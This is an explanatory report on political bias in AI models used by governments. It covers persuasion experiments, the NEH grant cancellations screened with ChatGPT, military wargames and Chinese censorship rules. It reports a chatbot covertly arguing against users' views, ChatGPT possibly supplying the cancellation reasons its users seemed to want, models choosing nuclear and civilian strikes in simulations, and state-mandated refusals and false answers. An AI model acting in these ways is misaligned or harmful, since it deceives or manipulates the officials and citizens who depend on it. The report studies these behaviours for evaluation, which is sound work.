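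| Area | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans' services | +5.5 | −1.8 |

The average Democrat in this group, with $100 million to spend, would have moved $5.7 million out of education after a conversation that typically lasted about five messages. Some of the smaller changes could be due to chance. The effect was clear relative to the neutral chatbot for education and veterans' services among these Democrats, and for education and public safety among these Republicans.

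In the other task, participants gave opinions on obscure policies, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage, and the Lacey Act, an American law against wildlife trafficking. On policies that conservatives usually support, the odds of a more favourable shift were about 2.7 times as high for Democrats who used the conservative chatbot as for Democrats who used the neutral one. On policies that liberals usually support, the conservative chatbot reduced support in both parties. The liberal chatbot did not raise support more than the neutral one did, because the neutral one had already moved both parties in the liberal direction. Since plain information can also change minds, a change of mind after using a model is not in itself evidence of a tilt, and a test needs a neutral comparison to separate the two effects.

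Afterwards, 54% of the participants who used a slanted chatbot said it was probably or definitely biased. Those who noticed the bias seem to have been swayed about as much as those who did not, but the sample was too small to settle this, and the researchers could not randomly assign who noticed. People who said they knew more than most about AI were somewhat less affected, but only on some measures.

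Fisher and colleagues also examined how the chatbots argued, using GPT-4 to label the budget conversations and people to check a sample of the labels. The slanted and neutral chatbots used similar persuasive techniques, such as appeals to values and to authority, but brought up different aspects of the budget. The conservative one talked about the safety of citizens and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal one about equity and vulnerable residents. An official who looked for manipulative language would have found about as much in the neutral chatbot's advice as in the slanted advice. The transport ministry's summary would likewise be slanted by its choice of considerations.

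It is unclear how far these results apply to officials. The participants had no expertise in city budgets, no colleagues to consult and nothing at stake. The researchers had also told the chatbots which side to take, so their political bias was probably stronger than most models' default bias. But newer models are probably more persuasive than GPT-3.5. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in two survey experiments with 19,145 responses. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

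### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that seems at first to contradict Fisher's. The researchers built their own chatbot service and gave people four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these users to three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

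The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), an effect barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues estimate that in a referendum on the question, the covert chatbot would have changed the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

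The main obstacle was that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of users had encountered it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, but 40% of users still never encountered it. This can't fully explain the small effect, because even if the entire effect fell on the 60% who did, it would be only about 0.06 standard deviations per person. The chatbot's instructions also limited it to a passing remark, at most once in a relevant conversation, and such remarks seem easy to ignore when the user didn't ask about the subject.

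Neither limit applies to advice on a task. An official who asks for a memo on basic income has raised the subject, and the whole memo is about it. The official may also want a recommendation. In Fisher's experiment, 48% of participants asked for the chatbot's opinion when dividing the budget, compared with about 6% when learning about an unfamiliar policy. A slanted memo can also affect policy without changing anyone's beliefs. An official with firm views on basic income may still forward a list of options that omits one, and a case officer can apply a score without having an opinion about it.

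A smaller test within the same project supports this reading. In the third week, before the main experiment began, the researchers paid users to discuss one assigned topic, social media, with a chatbot that gave either a favourable or a balanced view of social media. The favourable version shifted users' opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. That is five times the effect of eight weeks of covert remarks. An official working on an assigned file is in much the same position as those users, though social media is a milder subject than most that reach a minister.

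The result is still reassuring, because a supplier that put political asides in unrelated work would probably do very little to change civil servants' politics. A government has more reason to worry about political influence through the documents it asks for.

### Whether the official pushes back

Officials may argue less with a model than with a colleague. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner who took the opposite side. The researchers told some participants that the partner was a chatbot and others that it was a person, but a language model wrote every reply. Participants who believed they were talking to a machine argued back less and changed their minds more. When the researchers asked why, many said there is little point in trying to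 change a machine's opinion, because it has no real opinion or has one that its makers fixed in advance.

The habit of accepting a model's advice without objecting could easily carry over to government, even though exercise times are far from public policy and officials, unlike paid volunteers, have a duty to question advice. When a superior objects to a junior analyst's slanted list of options, the analyst has to defend it, and the superior learns something from how the analyst responds. That exchange doesn't happen if officials don't bother to object to a model.

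The volume of material makes checking harder still. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers and world championship debaters in experiments spanning 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, mainly because they supplied more information more quickly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. A briefing tool also gives an official a lot of information quickly, and every item may be true. To discover that the items were selected from one side, the official would need to know what else the model could have included.

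### Models that sort cases

Governments also use software to sort cases, such as applications, complaints or posts that may break a law. There is less evidence on how politically tilted models affect this sorting than on how they affect persuasion. Fisher and colleagues cite 2023 work by Feng and others that traced political biases from training text, through the models, to unfair results in later tasks. They also cite a 2024 study in *Nature* by Hofmann and others, which found that language models make covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect. That bias is racial, not partisan, but it shows that a model can treat people differently because of a feature of their writing that is irrelevant to the decision.

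In experiments on default lean, Sakhawat and colleagues' left-leaning models overlooked far-right articles even more often than far-left ones. Grok turned down nearly everything in Barmettler's referendum test, and a model that did this would judge grant applications harshly, whatever their politics.

Neither experiment measured how a tilted model's output affected an official's decision. Researchers could test this by giving case officers identical files with scores from differently tilted models and counting how often the final decisions differ. The best-documented case of a government using a model to sort files on a political question comes from a lawsuit. The political outlook in that case came mostly from the people who used the model.

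### The humanities grants

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds research in subjects such as history and philosophy. The grants were worth over $100 million. Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled on 7 May 2026 that the cancellations were unlawful. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) uses emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to describe how the government chose the grants.

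President Trump had ordered agencies to end funding for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated how closely each grant awarded under President Biden was connected with DEI and related subjects. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, then took over. Neither had experience of government or of awarding grants. Before he first met the agency's leaders, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality" and sorted the results into lists that included "Craziest Grants".

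Fox used ChatGPT to check grants that the staff had rated as unrelated to DEI. He pasted in the short description of each grant, asked "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and requested a yes or no with a factual explanation of less than 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications.

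ChatGPT marked a project to recover ancient Jewish texts attributed to Moses as DEI because it would give insight into Jewish thought. It also marked as DEI a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs, a history of American women in Paris, and a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes. Fortune (2026) found that ChatGPT had analysed 11 grants for heating and cooling equipment and marked two as DEI, including one for a museum in Vermont because it addressed "environmental sustainability".

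The wording of the question explains most of these answers. Almost any project about people relates in some way to diversity, so "at all" makes the test very easy to meet. The question also did not ask ChatGPT to weigh a connection with DEI against anything else, such as the quality of the research or the purposes for which Congress created the agency, which include supporting work on the culture of minorities. If Fox had asked whether each project served those purposes, ChatGPT would probably have said yes to many of the same grants, and its answers would have supported keeping them.

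McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may also have inferred from the repeated requests that the users wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. That would fit Törnberg and Schimmel's finding that models adjust their answers to the person who seems to be asking. Nobody tested this explanation here, and the wording of the question is enough to explain most of the answers. The answer about plastics is harder to explain either way and looks like a simple error.

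A partisan lean in ChatGPT is unlikely to explain why it marked harmless projects for cancellation. Most tests place OpenAI's models on the left, and a bias in favour of diversity programmes would not produce that result. The outlook in Fox's question would have remained even with a model that scored as perfectly neutral. An agency that tests only the model it buys will miss an outlook introduced by its staff's questions, so it also needs to review those questions.

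The government argued that it was lawfully carrying out the president's orders and reducing spending. An elected administration may change an agency's priorities within the law, and asking a model to help with that is not in itself a tilt. But Fox put the answers into a spreadsheet under the heading "DEI Rationale" and sent it to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, without telling him that ChatGPT had written them. The list was tilted relative to the task as its reader understood it, because someone in McDonald's position would take such a column as an assessment of each grant, when it came from a search for grounds to cancel.

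McDonald did check, and wrote to Fox on 1 April that projects should keep their funding where the rationale showed no DEI component. He had noticed the tilt but could not stop it. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation, and the cancellation letters went out with McDonald's signature, which DOGE staff had typed. In his testimony, McDonald disagreed with several of ChatGPT's explanations and said he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for the job.

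How much of the damage ChatGPT caused is uncertain. According to a wire story in TribLive, DOGE's first spreadsheet flagged 1,057 grants, and within two weeks Fox and Cavanaugh had added hundreds more that they considered DEI-related or wasteful. The final lists combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings and left out only about 40 of the Biden-era grants, so many of the others might have been cancelled without a model's help. McMahon held that DOGE had no legal authority to choose the grants and that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and her ruling did not depend on the use of AI. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) quotes her finding that DOGE "blatantly used" protected characteristics, such as race and gender, as criteria.

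The model did make the review faster and more uniform. An NEH application normally goes to a panel of specialists, then the agency's staff, then a council of 26 private citizens and finally the chair. Each of these people brings their own opinions. Fox asked ChatGPT the same question about more than a thousand projects, so any flaw in the question affected every answer. Commentary in Tech Policy Press connects the case to plans to use language models to undo large numbers of regulations with very little human oversight, which would repeat the method on a larger scale.

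### A small tilt across a million files

A tilt too small to notice in any one case can still change many decisions. Suppose an agency has a model score 1,000,000 applications and approves every one that scores above 500. The scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, so half the applications pass. If a tilt adds 10 points, a tenth of a standard deviation, to every score, then every application that would have scored above 490 passes. That is 53.98% of them, so approvals rise from 500,000 to about 540,000.

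The extra 40,000 applications all had untilted scores between 490 and 500. Two careful officials might disagree about any of them, so a reviewer who opened one would find a defensible decision. A reviewer who sampled 100 files would find, on average, 54 approvals instead of 50, but chance commonly shifts that number by 5. The reviewer would need about 1,200 files to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and would also have to know that the correct approval rate was 50%.

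A political tilt would favour some applicants over others. Suppose the model adds 10 points to applications from half the applicants, perhaps because they describe their work in terms that match its tilt, and takes 10 points from the rest. The first group's approval rate rises to 54% and the second's falls to 46%. About 20,000 approvals shift from the second group to the first, but the total stays at 500,000, so an agency that tracked only its overall approval rate would not detect the change.

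A scoring advantage makes a larger relative difference in competitive programmes. If only the top 5% of applications pass, a 10-point advantage raises an applicant's chance from 5% to about 6.1%, an increase of more than a fifth.

The model should be compared with human officials, who have biases too. Suppose 1,000 officials handle 1,000 applications each, and their biases, some generous and some strict, scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. Together, these biases would change the outcome of about 32,000 applications, not many fewer than the model's 40,000. But about half of the changes would be approvals and half rejections, so they would mostly cancel out in the total number of approvals. The net effect would typically be around 1,300 cases in either direction, about a thirtieth of the model's.

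Scattered bias still denies equal treatment to applicants who happen to get a strict official, but it doesn't move public money or permits steadily towards one side if the officials' biases are independent. They never fully are. Officials may come from the same universities, follow the same guidance and want to please the same minister. If they shared an average bias of 5 points, they would add about 20,000 approvals, and the scatter around that average would hardly change that total. Replacing them with a model makes the tilt worse only if the model's tilt is larger than the one they already share, and an agency can find that out only by measuring both.

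Officials and AI models also differ in how their mistakes get corrected. An applicant who appeals against an official's decision can get a second official with different biases, but an appeal to the same model is subject to the same tilt. However, once an agency has found a tilt in a model, it can correct every later decision with one change to the instructions or the scoring, whereas it would have to persuade 1,000 officials one at a time.

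## Effects on military and intelligence judgments

An applicant who loses a grant because a model is politically slanted can appeal, and the agency can correct the scores, but a missile strike cannot be undone. Military questions also mix facts, predictions and values more closely than grant applications do, so an officer who relies on a model needs to know which parts of its answer could be settled by evidence.

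### Where values enter military advice

"Objective" has a clear meaning when a staff officer asks an AI assistant how many tanks a neighbouring state has near the border. An analyst with good enough satellite images could check the answer. Two assistants with opposite politics should give the same count, and if they don't, at least one of them is wrong.

The neighbour's intentions are harder to judge, because no image shows them and its leaders may not have decided yet, so an assistant can only offer a probability. A single 30% forecast is hard to check, since it is compatible with either outcome, but over hundreds of forecasts, events given a 30% chance should happen about 30% of the time. Objectivity can therefore still be tested, though too late to help in the current crisis. Where evidence is thin, the assistant has to rely on assumptions about how hostile states usually are, and these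 can reflect a strategic outlook.

Models also propose courses of action. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project with Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft that aims to draft operation plans and test them in automated wargames. Some planning questions have right answers, such as whether the fuel will last, but whether the options should include a blockade, a negotiation or doing nothing depends partly on what the state wants to achieve.

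Advice on civilian harm combines an evidence-based estimate of how many civilians a strike would probably kill with a value judgment about whether that toll is acceptable. The law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilians and attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, but it gives no number for "excessive", so armed forces set their own thresholds. Drinkall reports that in Afghanistan in 2008, an urban strike expected to kill 35 civilians could require approval from the Secretary of Defense. Setting the threshold at 35 rather than 20 is a value judgment that evidence could not settle.

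Advice on escalation has the same structure. A model might estimate that a warning shot carries a 10% risk of war, but whether that risk is acceptable is a value judgment. An assistant that recommends the shot has made that judgment for the government, whether or not anyone designed it to.

### How readily models escalate

Early tests used models that are now obsolete. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4, make decisions for simulated nations. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first, and most occasionally took violent or nuclear action.

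*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the choices of 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with those of similar teams simulated by three OpenAI models, in a fictional crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 only 10 and GPT-4o only 9, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. GPT-4 and GPT-4o used a new AI weapon for targeting more often than the experts did, but all three models were also more inclined to hold fire unless fired upon, so the models were not consistently more aggressive. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, although political labels easily shift models' answers to political questionnaires.

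Newer models also escalate, at least in games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced an intention, which could be a lie. Claude reached the level of tactical nuclear strikes in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent, even when losing.

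All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a severe step that was then replaced with all-out war, under a rule that occasionally made a player's action more extreme to simulate accidents.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the situation. It escalated to tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Even so, an agency that tested the model only in crises without a deadline would have thought it unusually restrained.

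*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found models to be much more restrained. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. Each answer recommended one of a few fixed options to a named country. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Threats were more common. The share of answers recommending either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model.

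The two studies seem to contradict each other. Payne concludes that the taboo against nuclear weapons did not restrain the models, while Jensen and colleagues find their results consistent with it. The studies' different tasks probably explain most of the disagreement. Payne's models try to win a game of many turns, with repeated chances to cross the nuclear threshold against an opponent who is also escalating. The benchmark used by Jensen and colleagues has no winner, and models give only one piece of advice.

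A third experiment supports this explanation. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) told nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a board game. The opponent could not retaliate, a launch guaranteed victory, and the instructions said the leadership expected to win. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every version of the scenario. The same model looks extremely aggressive, fairly aggressive or restrained depending on the test, so no single figure describes its tendency to escalate.

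A model can be hawkish in some respects and dovish in others. In the nuclear benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use, but it advised against joining or keeping arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most likely to recommend no escalation and also the most likely to recommend nuclear use. The developer's nationality also predicted models' choices poorly. GLM and DeepSeek, which chose nuclear options most often, are Chinese, and so is ERNIE, which chose them least.

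### Whether the country's name changes the advice

An earlier benchmark from the same group, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), tested conventional foreign policy using 400 scenarios with the names of real countries inserted. In one, a country has declared an old border treaty void and must either accept the border or rush troops into the disputed area. The researchers posed it for India and Pakistan, the United States and Mexico, and other pairs.

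When the only choices were force or no force, three of the seven models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model did so for China, Russia or India. All seven models are now old. The result is also hard to label politically, because it could reflect either a bias in favour of Western power or a view of Western governments as aggressive.

The order of countries was different in the newer nuclear benchmark. Averaged across models, 31% of answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons when the model advised North Korea, compared with 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call these differences bias, because countries have different doctrines. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a sample of answers advising China, a quarter mentioned its policy of never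 using nuclear weapons first.

Whether such a difference is a fault depends on the task. An analyst who wants to predict North Korea's next move needs a model that takes North Korean doctrine into account. But if a planner asks what any state in a given position should do, and the advice changes when only the country's name changes, the advice is based on a stereotype.

Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, tested models on descriptions of conflict, which are closer to what an intelligence summary contains. They described 61 hypothetical violations of international law, then swapped the attacker and the victim and left every other word the same. Seven open models classified each act, rated its severity and defended each side, which produced 5,600 pairs of answers. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each pair from 0 to 15 for how unevenly it treated the two countries.

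All seven models treated pairs of countries in conflict or tension less evenly than fictional or friendly pairs. The difference ranged from 0.5 points for Google's Gemma to 2.1 for a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Most of the raw unevenness was noise. On the conflict scenarios, rewording a prompt's opening line without swapping the countries produced an average unevenness score of 2.5, and swapping them raised it to 3.8.

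In one scenario, an army abducts about 3,500 children under 15 and forces them to fight. Mistral's model discussed whether this could be genocide when Azerbaijan was the attacker and Armenia the victim, but not when the roles were reversed. Both answers called the act a grave or serious violation, so an official who read only one would not have noticed the difference.

When one country in a pair came out ahead, it was usually Israel rather than Iran (171 pairs to 22), South Korea rather than North Korea (192 to 23), Ukraine rather than Russia (176 to 28) and the United States rather than China (154 to 48). These counts partly reflect bias in the judge. When the researchers hid the countries' names from the judge in a smaller sample, the United States' lead over China almost disappeared, while Ukraine's lead over Russia shrank only a little.

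Some of the unevenness also came from knowledge of the world. One Qwen model accepted that Saudi Arabia had dropped a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building, but when Yemen was the attacker, it objected that Yemen's forces had no such capacity. The objection may well be accurate, but it makes the analysis of Yemen's hypothetical crime sound more doubtful than the analysis of Saudi Arabia's.

### How models weigh civilian harm

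Drinkall measured which targets models choose. In each of 90 simulated air conflicts, one model controlled six unnamed nations for 14 turns, with three actions per nation per turn. The 30 available actions included strikes on a refugee camp, a hospital and a residential area, which the law of war forbids unless the site has lost its protection. Llama 3.1 struck at least one civilian target in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in a third and Gemini 2.5 in a sixth.

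Such strikes were a small share of all actions. Llama averaged 3.5 per simulation out of a possible 252 actions, and Gemini averaged 0.9. But the law does not permit even a few attacks on hospitals, and a planner who asks for many options will eventually be offered one. The average expected toll of a strike on a civilian target, or on one with both civilian and military uses, also rose as the conflicts went on, from about 17 deaths in the first turns to 28 in the last.

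Changing the conflict's location among the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East rarely made a significant difference, although with ten simulations per model and region the study could easily have missed a modest one. The choice of model mattered much more. Drinkall infers that a defence ministry's choice of model also sets its level of legal and moral risk. The inference is sound for these three models, but the absolute rates mean little, because half the available actions were strikes and no human officers played the same game for comparison.

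### From simulation to command

All of these results depend on how researchers ask the question. For the nuclear benchmark, Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times and shuffled the options. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asks once cannot know how typical the answer is.

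Language can also affect whether a model launches. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of Touchent's English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Telling the model to write out all its reasoning in English raised the rate to 93%, while telling it to reason in Japanese about the same English prompt gave a rate of 37%. Allies who consult the same model in their own languages could therefore receive different advice about the same crisis. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

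Fixed answer options also distort the results. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. Some of the models' apparent hostility to arms control came from the lack of that option in the original questions.

The largest gap in these experiments is that none tested a model advising a commander. The models acted as leaders or answered test questions, and nobody questioned their advice, ignored it or consulted a lawyer. A commander might filter out most bad recommendations, or accept them as readily as participants in the city budget experiment accepted slanted comments. Real systems also give models documents and standing instructions, which could change their behaviour in either direction.

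The studies show that two models given the same briefing will often recommend different things, and that a buyer can measure this difference before deployment. They don't show how often real officers would escalate because of a model's advice. Researchers could test this in a wargame by randomly assigning officers to assistants with different inclinations and comparing the officers' final orders.

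### The standard for human analysts

American intelligence agencies could apply an existing standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, to a model's drafts. The directive, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources.

The directive requires analysts to work objectively by being aware of their own assumptions, considering contrary information and revising earlier judgments when new evidence calls for it. To remain independent, they may not shape an assessment to support a policy or please an audience. They must also describe the quality of their sources, separate information from assumption, consider alternative explanations and express probability in a fixed vocabulary, in which "likely" means 55 to 80% and "unlikely" means 20 to 45%.

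A language model can imitate much of this without meeting the standard. It can put "likely" into any sentence, but only a record of past forecasts would show whether the events it calls likely happen 55 to 80% of the time. The directive covers intelligence analysis but not the plans commanders make from it, so it gives no guidance on how much risk a recommended action should carry. The Pentagon plans objectivity benchmarks for the models it buys, and would have to decide whether to measure their analysis or their recommendations.

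### The Iraq estimates

In the best-known American intelligence failure of recent decades, analysts erred towards what leaders already believed. In October 2002 the intelligence agencies stated in a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion of March 2003, inspectors found neither stockpiles of these weapons nor an active nuclear programme.

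Much of the evidence was ambiguous, and the agencies interpreted it as a sign that Iraq had weapons programmes. The CIA judged that the high-strength aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were better suited to ordinary rockets, and they were right. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested mainly on the false story of one defector, code-named Curveball. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that analysts had in effect required proof that Iraq did not have weapons of mass destruction, and had disregarded or explained away evidence that it did not.

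Uncertainty also disappeared as the analysis passed from one document to the next. The public version of the 2002 estimate left out many of the qualifications in the secret one. If a conclusion depends on three independent inferences that are each 80% likely, all three hold only about 51% of the time. A summary that drops the word "likely" presents that conclusion as fact. A chain of AI-written summaries could repeat this error even if the models had no political lean, and a model with a lean would tend to drop the qualifications on one side.

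Official inquiries differed over whether political pressure had caused the failure. The Senate intelligence committee reported in 2004 that it had found no evidence of officials pressing analysts to change their judgments, and blamed groupthink. In a separate statement, three Democratic members said the pressure had been real and cited the CIA's ombudsman, who had described an unusual "hammering" of analysts. The Silberman-Robb commission agreed that pressure had not altered any judgment, but added that the analysts had worked in a climate that discouraged scepticism. In Britain, Lord Hutton's 2004 inquiry could not rule out that the prime minister's wish for a strong public dossier had subconsciously influenced the officials who wrote it.

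Analysts can evidently lean towards their leaders' expectations without being ordered to, and a model could do the same, given the flattery that Törnberg and Schimmel found. An official who asks for "the evidence that Iraq is rebuilding its nuclear programme" has told the model what to find, and the model has no career or professional reputation to make it resist.

### One border build-up, three summaries

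Suppose an analyst in country B gives an assistant four reports about neighbouring country A. Satellite images show 180 tanks near the border, up from 60 in January. A has held an exercise there every spring for six years, and the largest used 110 tanks. A has opened a field hospital, but the images show no blood supplies. In an intercepted call, an officer from A tells his wife that he will be home by 30 April. The table shows how three assistants might summarise these reports.

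| Subject | Hawkish assistant | Dovish assistant | Evidence-tracking assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | A has tripled its tanks at the border to 180. | A has 180 tanks at the border, where it exercises every spring. | A has 180 tanks at the border, up from 60 in January. Its largest spring exercise used 110. |
| Hospital | A has opened a field hospital, as armies do before an attack. | A's field hospital has no visible blood supplies. | A has opened a field hospital. Images show no blood supplies, but A could hide them. |
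| Phone call | (left out) | An officer expects to be home by 30 April. | One officer expects to be home by 30 April. He may not know A's plans. |
| Judgment | A is preparing to invade. | A is holding its annual exercise. | An attack within 30 days is unlikely, at about 25%. Confidence is low, because no source has access to A's leaders. |
| Decision favoured | Call up the reserves. | Keep talking and change nothing. | Depends on how much risk B's leaders accept. |

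All three summaries give the same tank count, and everything the hawkish and dovish assistants write before the final judgment is true. Their summaries are slanted by which facts they put together, what they leave out, and a final judgment that presents a possibility as a fact.

The 25% estimate is also a judgment, and careful analysts might say 15% or 40%. B's leaders cannot decide what to do from the estimate alone. Suppose being caught unprepared would do B ten times as much harm as calling up the reserves. B should then call them up if the chance of attack is above 10%, so 25% is high enough. If being caught unprepared would do only three times as much harm, the threshold is 33% and B should wait. B's leaders also have to consider that A might see the call-up as a threat and attack because of it.

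The tilted summaries hide this choice. Whichever assumption readers make about the consequences, they will call up the reserves if they take the hawkish summary to mean a 90% chance of attack, and wait if they take the dovish one to mean 5%. If B's leaders especially fear a surprise attack, they can openly choose to mobilise at a lower probability. They don't need an assistant that turns 25% into 90%, which would also keep them from telling a dangerous spring from an ordinary one.

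## Models built to follow a state's political line in China and the UAE

Chinese law requires AI services offered to the public to have a political outlook. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) reportedly hoped that a version of ChatGPT built for its government would have one too. The evidence is much better for China, because anyone can download and test many Chinese models.

### How China turns values into a test

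The Chinese government's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI include political requirements, which Pan and Xu (2026) describe in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve, which includes democracy, harmony and patriotism. It also bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before release. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) by CEIAS, a Slovak institute for Asian studies.

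*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, makes broad values such as "harmony" specific enough for engineers to test. The current version, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu helped draft it. The standard lists 31 risks, of which eight are breaches of core socialist values and nine are forms of discrimination. The others include copyright infringement, invasion of privacy and unreliable answers. Each provider builds three banks of test questions and updates them at least monthly.

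| Question bank | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | At least 90% of sampled answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

Providers must also keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and reject any source of training text if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy".

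The third bank has to include questions about China's political system, beliefs and image, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse every political question. The model has to answer some of them without breaching the values, and the safest way to do that is to repeat the official account. However, CEIAS points out that companies most likely write these questions themselves, so a model could stay within the limit on refusals and still refuse many harmless questions that resemble sensitive ones. The standard's American translators also think it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter measures while its AI companies compete so fiercely.

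### Refusals and official narratives

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the American models refused at most 2.8% of the time. Among the Chinese models, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not simply more cautious about everything. ChatGLM had the lowest of these rates and its version predated the 2023 rule, which suggests that the rule made a difference. But ChatGLM also has academic origins, and the study could not establish the cause.

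Users at least know that something is missing when a model refuses to answer, but they may not notice when an answer is false. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested which political requests models refuse. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as a petition, and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China and 24% of the same requests set in a foreign democracy. The models refused requests to organise people (60%) more often than requests to express an opinion (33%), and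 they refused most requests to organise in support of the government. Earlier research similarly found that Chinese internet censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but suppressed posts that could bring people together.

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. DeepSeek V3.1 did so in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. In December 2025, using a larger set of questions, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot, agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

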